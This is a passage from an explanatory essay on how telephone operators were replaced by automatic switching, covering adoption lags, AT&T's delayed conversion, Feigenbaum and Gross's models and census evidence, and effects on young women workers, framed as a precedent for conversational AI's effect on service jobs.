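# What the automation of telephone operators, elevator operators and bank tellers predicts for conversational AI

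## Interactive service jobs and how their automation is measured

For much of the twentieth century, people who made a telephone call, rode an elevator or drew money from a bank dealt with a worker who provided the service on the spot. Telephone operators connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. Elevator operators drove the car from floor to floor and worked the doors. Bank tellers took deposits and paid out cash at a counter. Machines later took over work in all three jobs, which makes the jobs natural precedents for conversational AI, meaning software built on large language models that serves customers by text or voice in ordinary language.

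Any comparison depends on what "automated" means. Some people call a job automated once a machine exists that could do it, others once most firms have bought the machine, and others once the workers have gone, and these events can be decades apart.

### Work in front of the customer

In an interactive service job, the worker produces the service while dealing directly with the customer. The sociologist Robin Leidner studied such work at an insurance company and a fast-food chain. Leidner (1999), in *Emotional Labor in Service Work*, describes employers who try to manage their workers' feelings and manner as well as their output, and who also try to manage customers' behaviour. Leidner writes that workers and management compete for control of the work in a factory, and that the customer's involvement makes this a "three-way contest for control".

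Doerflinger (2022), in *Social interactions at work*, gives the customer a larger part in the job. The worker and the customer often settle what the service is as they go along, so the customer helps to produce it, and the worker has to guess what the customer knows and wants. Bélanger and Edwards (2013), in *The nature of front-line service work*, think that describing service work as a triangle of employer, worker and customer overstates the customer's role. Customers can bargain with a supplier but do not directly shape how it organises production. This seems partly right for automation, since the employer decides whether to install a machine. But customers can still refuse to use it, complain about it or take their business elsewhere, which gives them a good deal more influence than buyers of cloth had over the power loom.

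Cloth buyers did not have to learn anything when the loom arrived, and most of them never saw one. But customers deal directly with a machine that replaces a counter clerk. The machine fails if they will not cooperate, and they often end up doing part of the clerk's old job, an arrangement known as self-service.

The fast-food chain Leidner studied was McDonald's. Dollars & Sense's *Scripted Talk* recounts from her book that the company had set a fixed routine for counter workers: greet the customer, take the order, assemble it, present it, receive payment, then say thank you and ask for repeat business. If a restaurant with this routine installs a touchscreen for orders and payment, customers have to search the menu and enter their orders themselves. Some of the labour the restaurant saves has then moved to customers, who do it unpaid. Because no payroll or employment statistic records this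 work, measuring the saving from the payroll alone overstates it.

### Tasks and occupations

When a touchscreen handles ordering and payment, a person still assembles the food and hands it over. Economists therefore distinguish tasks from occupations, which are bundles of tasks. Bessen (2016), an economist at Boston University, defines automation as machines performing part or all of an occupational task. Whole occupations seldom disappear this way. Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports that, of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen could attribute only the elevator operator's disappearance by 2010 largely to automation. Other occupations had disappeared for other reasons.

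The same distinction applies to AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers evaluated AI output on thousands of tasks, found capabilities improving quickly across many occupations. But it warns against concluding that those occupations will disappear, because many of them mix text with physical or interpersonal work. Automating one task can even raise the wages of the people who do the rest, depending on how much expertise the automated task required.

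Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that the more a task interacts with others, the harder it is to automate. They give automatic washers and dryers as an easy case, because the machine does the laundry and little else has to change. An interdependent task is one that other parts of the business rely on, so changing it means changing them too. When shops adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s, the scanner replaced labour at the checkout, but shops that wanted the full benefit also needed computer systems, inventory software, suppliers willing to change their packaging, trained staff and customers who understood the new arrangement. Similarly, a robot waiter may carry plates, but someone or something must also take orders, clear tables and bring the bill, in step with the kitchen and with the pace at which people eat. Interactive service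 jobs are likely to present the same difficulty, since the person at the counter tends to be the one who sorts out whatever has gone wrong behind it.

### Four dates that people confuse

The history of an automated job includes at least four separate events: someone builds a working machine, a business first uses it, most of the businesses that could use it do so, and employment in the job falls. These events can be far apart in time. Suppose, for example, that someone builds a machine that checks guests into hotels. A hotel employs four desk clerks without the machine and two with it, until a later model reduces that to one.

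| Year | Event | Hotels | Hotels with the machine | Desk clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | An inventor demonstrates a working machine | 10,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 1962 | The first hotel installs one | 12,000 | 1 | about 48,000 |
| 1985 | Half of all hotels have one | 20,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 1998 | Nine hotels in ten have one | 22,000 | 19,800 | 48,400 |
| 2010 | Every hotel has the later model | 22,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

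The automation of the desk clerk can defensibly be said to have taken 12, 35, 48 or 60 years, depending on the measure. In 1985, half the hotels had the machine, but the country had 60,000 clerks, 50% more than when the inventor first showed it, because the number of hotels had doubled. Judged by that headcount, the machine had eliminated no jobs. But with four clerks each, the 20,000 hotels would have employed 80,000 people, so on that comparison the machine had already removed 20,000 jobs. The comparison assumes that the same hotels would have opened without the machine, which nobody can observe. Most disputes about whether a technology "destroyed jobs" involve a choice between comparing employment with its earlier level and comparing it with what it would have been without the technology.

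An adoption lag is the time between a working invention and its use in a stated share of the places where it could be used. The share matters: the hotel machine has a lag of 35 years for half of hotels and 48 for nine-tenths. Researchers have long fitted an S-shaped curve to such shares. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give its usual form:

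$$Y_t = \frac{\delta_1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_2 + \delta_3 t)}}$$

$Y_t$ is the share of potential users who have adopted by time $t$, $\delta_1$ is the share at which adoption levels off, $\delta_2$ sets the curve's timing, and $\delta_3$ sets its speed. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at half its final level, and slows again as the last users adopt.

The S-curve counts adopters but doesn't measure how much they use the technology. A hotel with a machine in the lobby is an adopter whether one guest in ten uses it or nine in ten. Measures of intensity often don't follow an S-curve. The usual measure of intensity for automated customer service is the resolution rate, the share of customer enquiries that an automated system settles without a human employee. A company can truthfully announce that it has adopted such a system while its staff still handle most enquiries.

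Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 41 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, based on 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. This lag is closer to the time until first use in a country than the time until widespread use. Some of the fall may be because technologies invented after 2000 have not existed long enough to show a lag of 50 years.

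In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) divide the path from AI invention to use into four parts: what a model can do, the products developers build on it, the time users need to learn a product, and the time organisations and laws need to adapt. In medicine, the later parts can take years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

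### Why fewer workers per site need not mean fewer workers

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish displacement, the loss of work to machines, from reinstatement, the appearance of new tasks that employ people again. They attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before they wrote to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

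The two effects can balance in the national figures without balancing for any particular person. Incumbent workers hold the job when it is automated, while later cohorts reach working age afterwards. A 50-year-old desk clerk who loses her post and a school-leaver who would once have applied for it both need other work, but only the clerk has seniority to lose and a trade to unlearn. The employment rate for young people does not measure what happens to incumbents like her.

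A third influence is the demand response, which is how much more of a service people buy, or firms supply, when it becomes cheaper to provide. For example, a chain with 500 branches and 40 staff in each employs 20,000 people. If a new machine cut the staff each branch needs by 35%, to 26, the chain would need about 769 branches, or 54% more, to keep employing 20,000 people (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

To keep total employment steady, the number of branches must grow by a larger percentage than staff per branch falls, and the gap widens as the cuts get larger. A 10% cut in staff per branch requires 11% more branches, a 50% cut requires twice as many, and a 90% cut requires ten times as many. If branches can run without staff, opening more of them won't preserve any jobs.

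Whether demand grows by enough is an empirical question, and *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) offers a simple model of it. Employment is $L = D(p)/A$, where $A$ is output per worker, $p$ is the price and $D(p)$ is the quantity customers buy at that price. If competition keeps the price in line with labour cost, so that $p = w/A$ where $w$ is the wage, a 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by roughly $(\epsilon - 1)$%, where $\epsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Automation therefore adds jobs in the industry if $\epsilon$ is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1.

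Both have happened in the same industry. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982. He argues that when cloth is expensive, most people can't afford all the cloth they have uses for, so they buy much more when the price falls. Once they own about as much as they want, a further fall in price increases sales very little.

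Wages are only part of the cost of running a branch. If they make up 40% of it, a 35% cut in staff lowers the total cost by 14%. For that saving to lead to 54% more branches, the elasticity of demand would have to be nearly 3, and customers would have to spend about a third more in total. If labour were the only cost, an elasticity of 1 would be enough.

The calculation also holds only if customers keep coming to branches. A channel shift occurs when customers start getting the service another way, so that the place or process containing the job is no longer needed. If the chain's customers start to order from home, branches close and their staff leave regardless of what the machine inside the branch can do, so an observer who looked only at that machine would miss the cause.

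### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict the outcome of a new one. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a method in which the forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case within that distribution. His example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared, he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

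Choosing the class is difficult. It must be broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough for the cases to resemble the new one. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) notes that Kahneman and his co-author Amos Tversky left little guidance beyond the advice to use similar cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes. Three jobs are far too few to give a distribution, and they are a biased sample because people remember them for having been automated. They can still offer detail about how replacement happened and what delayed it. Forecasters still dispute whether AI belongs in a class with earlier technologies at all, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records.

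The same four questions apply to each of the three jobs and to conversational AI. The first is whether customers trusted the machine enough to use it, and whether they had a choice. The second is how much time passed between the four dates, and what caused the delay. Pace is easiest to measure at a telephone exchange, which had a cutover, the moment when it switched from operators to dialling; most workplaces have no such moment. The third is what happened to the workers, with incumbents and later cohorts counted separately. The fourth is whether the gains went to owners as profit, to customers as lower prices or better service, or to the remaining employees as higher pay. Under self-service, the work customers have taken on must be subtracted from their gain.

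## Why replacing telephone operators took ninety years

The telephone industry is a convenient first case because one company dominated it and kept records of its decisions. From the 1880s to the 1980s, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran the Bell System, a group of regional companies. The group served about half of US telephones in 1907 and nearly 80% by 1932. An inventor in Kansas City designed an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T did not replace its last local switchboard operators until 1978.

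Feigenbaum and Gross, whose study of AT&T appeared in *Management Science* in 2024, argue that the company didn't have the problems that often make firms slow to adopt machines. It had plenty of capital, followed the technology closely and didn't depend on an outside supplier, because it owned Western Electric, which made its equipment.

### How an operator connected a call

When a caller lifted the receiver, a small lamp lit on a switchboard at the telephone exchange. An "A" operator saw the lamp, plugged her headset into the caller's line and asked for the number. On some boards she could connect local calls herself. More often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the circuit. Some calls between exchanges also needed a "tandem" operator to reach the second exchange.

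The "A" operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. At peak times she might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, while a "B" operator might connect 800 to 1,000. Other operators set up long-distance connections, looked up numbers for callers who had only a name, and sorted out wrong numbers and faulty lines.

By 1900, operators connected calls quickly. In Chicago, the average time to connect a local call fell from 45 seconds in 1887 to 6.2 seconds in 1900, according to *Only Connect* (2017), a history of telephone switching. Electric lamps had replaced shutters that operators had to reset by hand, and operators now said "Number please" instead of "Hello", which had tended to start conversations.

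Operators also did things for customers that an automatic switch could not. Econ Focus' *Goodbye, operator* (2019) describes operators in the early decades who knew their 50 to 100 customers by name, took messages, made wake-up calls, gave out sports scores and sent for the police.

### Strowger's switch and AT&T's delay

Almon Strowger, the Kansas City inventor, was an undertaker. The usual story is that a local operator was sending his customers to a rival, though nobody can now tell whether she was. His switch replaced the operator's hand with a metal arm that could reach 100 lines, arranged in ten groups of ten. To call subscriber 57, the caller pressed one key five times to move the arm to the right group, a second key seven times to move it to the right line, and a third key to make the connection.

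Each telephone needed five wires and two batteries, while Bell's newest telephones had two wires and no battery. Engineers at Strowger's company soon replaced the keys with a dial, which sent the right number of electrical pulses when the caller turned it. They also connected switches in stages, so that the first digits selected a second switch and the later digits selected a line. With four digits, a caller could reach 10,000 lines.

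The company opened its first commercial exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, for 80 subscribers. *Only Connect* reports that about 200,000 Americans had automatic service by 1910, while Econ Focus gives the figure as 300,000. All of them were customers of independent telephone companies, which were outside the Bell System. Thousands of these companies had started after Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s.

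AT&T had tried automatic switching too. In the early 1900s, a few dozen Bell exchanges bought a 100-line system that proved inadequate. A 10,000-line system followed in 1903 but brought no "material savings or better service than manual", according to an internal company history. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022), an earlier draft of the AT&T study, gives this account. AT&T's engineers later inspected Strowger exchanges in several cities and ran trials in Newark in 1913 and in Wilmington, Delaware, in 1917.

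Machines did not match operators on speed and errors until about then. In 1917 AT&T advised its regional companies to adopt automatic switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, on equipment from Strowger's old company, by then called Automatic Electric.

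| Date | Event or share of telephones on dial |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger designs his switch |
| 1892 | First commercial automatic exchange, La Porte |
| 1917 | AT&T recommends automatic switching for large cities |
| November 1919 | First Bell dial service, Norfolk |
| 1920 | 2% of Bell telephones |
| 1930 | 32% of Bell telephones |
| 1940 | 60% of Bell telephones |
| 1950 | 75% of all US telephones |
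| 4 June 1978 | Last Bell exchange converts, Santa Catalina Island, California |

The figures for 1920 and 1950 come from *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010), and those for 1930 and 1940 from Feigenbaum and Gross. Histories disagree about the start and end of automation. Econ Focus dates Bell's first fully automated office to December 1921, apparently referring to the Omaha office that used a switch Bell designed. *Only Connect* puts the last manual Bell exchange in Maine, while Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, reports a hand-operated switchboard near Fresno that lasted until 1991.

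The ninety years run from Strowger's design to the last Bell exchange. Bell passed the halfway mark in the 1930s, which gives an adoption lag of 45 to 50 years from the design, but only 15 to 20 years from Bell's start in Norfolk. Bell waited 30 years to begin and took another 59 to finish, and the two delays have rather different causes.

### Why AT&T changed its mind

AT&T's engineers thought manual switching would become unworkable in large cities. Among $N$ subscribers there are $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, so doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the connections an exchange must be able to make. A town with 1,000 subscribers has 499,500 possible pairs. A city with 45,000 has just over a billion, and many large cities had reached that size by 1910. As a network grew, operators had to reach more positions on the board, learn more exchange names and pass more calls to other exchanges.

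The square law seems to describe the complexity of the largest exchanges better than it describes the cost of telephone service in general. Operators handle only the calls people make, and most pairs of subscribers never speak. Between 1902 and 1917, when nearly all US switching was manual, the number of telephones grew fivefold and calls more than fourfold, but the industry's workforce only a little more than tripled, according to census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce. These national totals cover every kind of telephone worker and may hide rising costs in the biggest cities.

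AT&T also worried about running out of operators. It hired mostly young, white, American-born women, and wanted them to have a pleasant voice, legible handwriting and a temperament "not easily ruffled by irritable customers". In a 1930 memorandum, the company warned that if growth continued, it would need most of the women who fitted this description within a few years. That looks exaggerated, because in 1910 operators made up only a little over 1% of young, white, American-born women in the cities that automated earliest, although the share was rising quickly in the years before a city automated. AT&T could also have at least postponed the problem by hiring more widely.

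Manufacturing pay in the US more than doubled between 1914 and 1919 and pulled up pay elsewhere. *Only Connect* and Econ Focus both treat this as the main trigger for AT&T's decision to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross are more doubtful, because they find that cities where more young women had jobs did not automate sooner. But their test compares cities, so it would miss a nationwide rise in wages. Most likely, AT&T began when it did because wages rose during the war and a machine finally worked as well as an operator, and it then automated cities in an order determined by their size.

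*Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* gives more credit to competition from Automatic Electric, which it argues forced Bell to catch up. The timing does not fit very well. AT&T's share of US telephones had fallen to 51% in 1907 but recovered to 63% by 1917, so it was winning customers back with a manual network. Automatic Electric probably mattered more as a supplier. AT&T studied its exchanges, bought its equipment and, according to MIT Technology Review, licensed Strowger's patents in 1916.

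### What else had to change

Switching calls was an extreme case of an interdependent task. Bell's telephones had no dials, so every subscriber needed a new telephone, along with a new number and directory. Operators had also timed calls for billing and helped callers who wanted information or the police, so the company had to find other ways to do both. Exchanges needed different wiring, mechanics to maintain the machines and sometimes a new building. Automation also replaced wages, which varied with the number of calls, with a fixed capital cost. AT&T's rates had been based on the old costs, and it could not change them without permission from state regulators.

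Telephone numbers were one of the harder problems. In a city with several exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a number, such as "Burbank 5553". A dial had only digits, and AT&T's executives doubted that customers could reliably dial six or seven. In 1917 William Blauvelt, an AT&T employee, proposed printing letters next to the digits on the dial and bolding the first letters of each exchange's name in the directory. The caller would dial BUR-5553, which the machine received as 287-5553. Customers could keep using the familiar exchange names, although a city could no longer have two names that produced the same digits, as Burbank and Cupertino would. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service might not have been feasible without this idea.

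Big cities also needed a better switch than Strowger's, which could choose among only 100 lines. Each extra stage added equipment to every call. Bell's engineers designed a "sender", which stored the dialled number and translated it into separate instructions for the switches. Bell's "panel" switch could then choose among 500 lines, and a call could take a route that didn't depend on the digits dialled. A few senders could serve a whole exchange because each call needed one only briefly.

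Automatic exchanges also had to work with manual ones. A large city converted one exchange at a time, over years or decades, and in the meantime people with dial telephones had to be able to call people without them. Bell used partly mechanical switchboards to connect the two kinds of exchange.

Through trial and error, AT&T developed a procedure it could repeat. A regional company planned a conversion two or three years ahead, prepared the building, handed out telephones and directories, and hired temporary operators for jobs that would soon disappear. The cutover usually came at midnight on a Saturday, when few people were calling. Technicians took a few minutes to cut the wires to the switchboard and connect them to the machine.

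### A model of why partial automation can lose money

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain how a company could sensibly reject a machine that does a task more cheaply than a person. A monopolist makes a product that requires $n$ activities, such as billing and directories. Each activity has one task of its own and also depends on a shared task, which in this case is switching. Either people or machines can do each task. The cost of activity $i$ is

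$$g(i) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(\gamma_0 + \gamma_i) - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\gamma_0 = \gamma_i)$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is 1 if a machine does the switching and 0 if people do it, and $\gamma_i$ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating either task saves $\alpha/2$. The last term is a further saving of $\beta$ that the company gets only if both tasks use the same method. Billing by hand goes well with switching by hand, for example, because the operator who connects a call can also write the ticket.

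The cost of a unit of output is $n$ times the sum of the $g(i)$, because a business with more activities is more complicated to run. If all the activities are alike, the cost is $n^2 g$. Automating each task also requires a fixed investment of $\theta$, so automating everything costs $(n+1)\theta$.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$. With no automation, the unit cost is $1 - 0.2 = 0.80$, in units of $n^2$. If the company automates only the switching, it saves 0.15 on that task but loses the 0.20 saving from matching methods, so the cost rises to 0.85. If it automates everything, it saves 0.30 and keeps the 0.20, so the cost falls to 0.50. Automating only the switching would lose money even if the switch were free, and this is true whenever $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha/2$. If $\beta$ were 0.1, automating only the switching would lower the cost from 0.90 to 0.85 and could be profitable.

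Whether it pays to automate everything depends on the size of the market. In the model, customers buy $M - aP$ units at price $P$, where $M$ is market size. The company's maximum profit is $(M - ac)^2/4a$ minus its fixed costs, where $c$ is the unit cost. The table uses $a = 1$, ten activities and $\theta = 100$.

| What the company automates | Unit cost | Fixed cost | Profit if M = 100 | Profit if M = 200 |
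|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 0 | 100 | 3,600 |
| Switching only | 85 | 100 | −44 | 3,206 |
| Everything | 50 | 1,100 | −475 | 4,525 |

The company in the smaller market should keep its operators, and the company in the larger market should replace its whole system. Neither should automate switching and leave the rest of the system unchanged. A manager who compared only the machine with the operator would make the wrong choice in both markets.

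The model depends heavily on $\beta$, which nobody has measured, and it shows only that a company could be in this position, not that AT&T was. The evidence that AT&T was comes mostly from company documents, which describe the long list of changes, and partly from the census. Feigenbaum and Gross compared telephone workers between 1910 and 1940 in 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had a cutover before the 1940 census. After a cutover, local telephone companies employed roughly 10% more female clerks, 14% more electrical engineers and 9% more managers than they otherwise would have. They employed far fewer operators, although the fall was smaller than the 70–80% AT&T's engineers had predicted. These changes show that the companies did reorganise. They don't prove that the need to reorganise caused the delay, but they fit that explanation better than the idea that AT&T was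 simply waiting for a cheaper switch.

Feigenbaum and Gross reject the alternative explanation that AT&T was slow to replace operators because it could not separate switching from their other tasks, monitoring and billing. Their reason is that the company did separate them after a cutover, by giving the leftover tasks to other workers.

### Why small exchanges came last

By the early 1920s AT&T had a working switch and a good idea of how to install it, but needed more than 50 years to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the number of small exchanges. If the cost of manual switching grows with the number of possible pairs of subscribers, automating an exchange with $Q$ subscribers saves about $\frac{1}{2}(c - c')Q^2$, where $c$ and $c'$ are the costs per pair with operators and with machines. Automating an exchange with 10,000 subscribers would then save 400 times as much as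 automating one with 500, although it is only 20 times as large. The square probably exaggerates the difference, for the reason given above. But ordinary fixed costs would also favour automating large exchanges first, because preparing a building and organising a cutover cost less per telephone there.

Larger cities tended to get dial exchanges first. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least one, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. In 1936, the average automatic exchange served about 5,900 telephones, more than twice as many as the average manual one. About 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, which left many small exchanges to convert. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it converted.

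But the independents had installed their first automatic exchanges in small towns decades earlier. According to Econ Focus, this was because automatic switches became more expensive per customer as a network grew, so they suited small companies. That is almost the opposite of what Feigenbaum and Gross say about AT&T. Both accounts can be right if they describe different periods. Strowger's early switches did not scale well, and Bell's sender and panel switch largely solved that problem around 1920. Small towns also had a reason to automate because they could not afford to pay an operator overnight for a handful of calls. Bell had used automatic switches in some small places as a stopgap until it had enough customers there to justify an operator.

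The size of the exchange seems to have mattered more than the size of the company. *Upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* found that in 1939, among companies with more than 1,000 telephones and at least some on dial, larger companies did not have a significantly higher share on dial. Three of the five companies with over 90% of their telephones on dial served fewer than 10,000. Some small exchanges ran profitably on machines long before Bell automated its own small exchanges, because Bell had larger savings to make elsewhere first.

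### Other explanations

Galambos (1992) argues in *Theodore N. Vail and the role of innovation* that Bell innovated faster than economists often expect of a monopoly, whose customers have nowhere else to go. Bell's productivity grew by 3.8% a year between 1947 and 1979, compared with 1.8% for the private domestic economy. But most Bell telephones already had dials by 1947, so these figures are little help in understanding the slow start to automation.

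The independents are a better test of whether competition sped up automation. Many of them competed with Bell, and by 1915 they had about 400,000 automatic lines when Bell had none. But they served around a third of US telephones, so only about a tenth of their lines were automatic, 23 years after La Porte. Competition may have helped, but most of the companies that faced it kept their operators too.

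Regulation probably does not explain the delay, since if anything it gave AT&T a reason to buy switches. State regulators limited the return that AT&T could earn on its capital, which gave it less reason to cut costs because it could not keep the savings. But this kind of regulation also rewards investment, because a company that spends more on equipment can ask for higher rates. Newspapers often reported that a rate increase came with the new dial telephones.

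Other countries were also slow to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so American rate regulation cannot explain their delays. But these services were also monopolies, so they do not show how fast a competitive industry would have automated.

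The Depression and the Second World War slowed the conversion. Bell planned few new conversions in the early 1930s, and wartime limits on copper almost stopped installation. But even if the Depression and the war together added 15 years, which is a generous estimate, Bell would still have needed 44 years to get from Norfolk to Santa Catalina.

If unions had any effect on automation, they probably sped it up. Operators went on strike nearly 100 times between 1900 and 1920, and a strike could shut down a city's telephone service. In their 2022 draft, Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities with an operators' union were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a dial exchange by 1940, after allowing for population. Strikes had a similar association with dial exchanges, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. The 2023 version omits these results, and they do not establish cause,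 but they are evidence against the idea that unions delayed automation.

### How customers learned to dial

AT&T had doubts about its customers as well as its machines. Its engineers worried about handing a complicated system to subscribers "without the supervision of a skilled operator". Milton Mueller, a telecommunications scholar, told Econ Focus that Bell wanted telephoning to be as easy as possible and saw dialling as work for the customer. Dialling was an early form of self-service, and *Only Connect* compares it to automated supermarket checkout.

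Telephone companies taught people to dial through newspaper and radio announcements, short films shown before the main feature at cinemas, and demonstrations in person. In most towns subscribers had no real choice, because the whole exchange changed over on the same night. Anyone who disliked dialling could complain, ask an employee to place the calls or give up the telephone.

Two complaints about dial telephones are on record because powerful people made them. When the New York Telephone Company converted Wall Street in 1924, the banker J. P. Morgan refused to use a dial, and the company laid a special line to give his office manual service. In May 1930 the US Senate passed a resolution ordering all dial telephones removed from its side of the Capitol and its offices within 30 days. The Senate objected that its members now had to do the work of operators. Clarence Dill of Washington complained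 that dialling took two hands and good light, and that turning the dial slightly too little gave a wrong number.

Some younger senators preferred the dial. A day before the deadline, Millard Tydings of Maryland proposed letting each senator choose, but the opponents of dialling blocked him. The telephone company then offered telephones that worked either by dial or through an operator, and the Senate accepted.

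Other customers had wanted to get rid of operators from the start. When the La Porte exchange opened in 1892, the *New York Tribune* looked forward to doing away with the "sometimes impudent and lazy girls" at the switchboard. The independents advertised automatic service as more private and less prone to mistakes, and customers tended to blame operators for wrong numbers.

AT&T considered customer sentiment before making its 1917 recommendation, but the evidence of what customers preferred is mostly anecdotal. The best numerical evidence is indirect and comes from the 2022 draft, which tracked telephones in cities of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 people. Residential lines grew by more than half of their 1919 level within ten years of a cutover, with no sign of faster growth beforehand. Dialling evidently did not drive many people away, but it may not be what attracted new subscribers. Automatic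 exchanges could take on subscribers whom a crowded switchboard could not, and a household that wanted a telephone in those cities had to accept one with a dial.

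## What happened to telephone operators and to later cohorts

In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Most did not stay long, and internal AT&T memoranda put turnover at up to 40% a year. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that 13.7% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

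Their article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* follows both incumbent operators and later cohorts of young women. It is a companion to their study of why AT&T automated so slowly. They chose the case partly because operators' share of women's jobs was similar to the share of all US jobs that cashiers or customer service workers hold today.

### Why the national figures mislead

The census counts below cover operators who worked for telephone companies, and in the last row those who ran private switchboards for hotels, hospitals and other businesses. "Young" means aged 16 to 25.

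| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company operators | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Young, white, American-born women among them | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| White, American-born women over 25 among them | 11,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 92,000 |
| Operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |

During the 1920s Bell moved almost a third of its telephones to dial, and the number of operators still rose by 35%. The number fell in the 1930s but seems to have recovered strongly. *Telephone Operators*, an article on the engineering history wiki ETHW, puts AT&T's peak at more than 350,000 operators in the late 1940s, when most American telephones already had dials. The network kept growing, and long-distance calls still needed an operator.

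The operators' ages changed much more than their number. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of young operators fell by about 60% while the number over 25 rose by half. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls and enquiries, was harder than connecting local calls, and companies wanted experienced women for it. Much of the loss therefore fell on young women whom the companies never hired. But the Depression also discouraged hiring in the 1930s, and its effect cannot be separated from that of dial telephones in the national totals.

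### Comparing cities and following women

To separate the two, Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city switched to dial service. AT&T kept no complete list, so they used a 1937 company document covering 164 large US cities and read more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find dates for the rest. Local papers nearly always reported the switch because subscribers had to know when to start dialling. The main analysis uses the same roughly 2,800 smaller cities as their AT&T study, because those cities usually switched entirely in one night.

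Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939, so only Lawrence had dial service at the time of the 1930 census. The study compares employment changes in cities like Lawrence with those over the same years in cities that had not converted. It adjusts for population because larger cities tended to convert first. The comparison removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as longer schooling.

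Telephone companies don't appear to have favoured cities where young women's job prospects were already improving, which would have made the comparison misleading. Employment rates had been moving in similar ways in both groups of cities, and the results hold after adjusting for the growth expected from each city's mix of industries.

Following individual women was harder because historians usually link people between censuses by name, age and birthplace, which fails when a woman takes her husband's name. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census and marriage records to their relatives. They linked 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, or about 17% and 18% of the women they looked for.

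These women are not a random sample. Fewer than 10% of the 1920 operators who lived apart from relatives had a page on the site, and such women probably depended more than most on their own wages. Feigenbaum and Gross gave extra weight to the kinds of women who were hard to find, but this helps only if the women they found resemble the ones they missed. However, a cutover did not affect a woman's chance of being in the sample, so the comparison between cities should be more reliable than the sample itself.

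They also matched about three-quarters of the operators with working women from the same neighbourhood who were of similar age and had the same race, marital status and family background. Each of these operators had about five matches on average. The calculation is

$$Y = \beta_1(\text{Operator} \times \text{Cutover}) + \beta_2\,\text{Operator} + \delta + X\varphi + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is an outcome for a woman ten years later, such as whether she has a job. $\delta$ stands for whatever affected all working women in her city that decade, $X$ for her own characteristics, and $\varepsilon$ for everything unexplained. $\beta_2$ is the gap in $Y$ between operators and their neighbours in cities without a cutover, and $\beta_1$ is how much a cutover changed that gap.

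### Turnover as a cushion

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a city fell immediately and permanently by 50% to 80%. This eliminated nearly 2% of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held there. Because turnover was high, each lost job would have been a first job for several women.

High turnover could in principle have let companies shed most of the operators they no longer needed without dismissing any permanent employees. Companies planned a conversion two or three years ahead. If 40% of operators left each year and the company hired only temporary replacements, 36% of the original staff would remain after two years and 22% after three.

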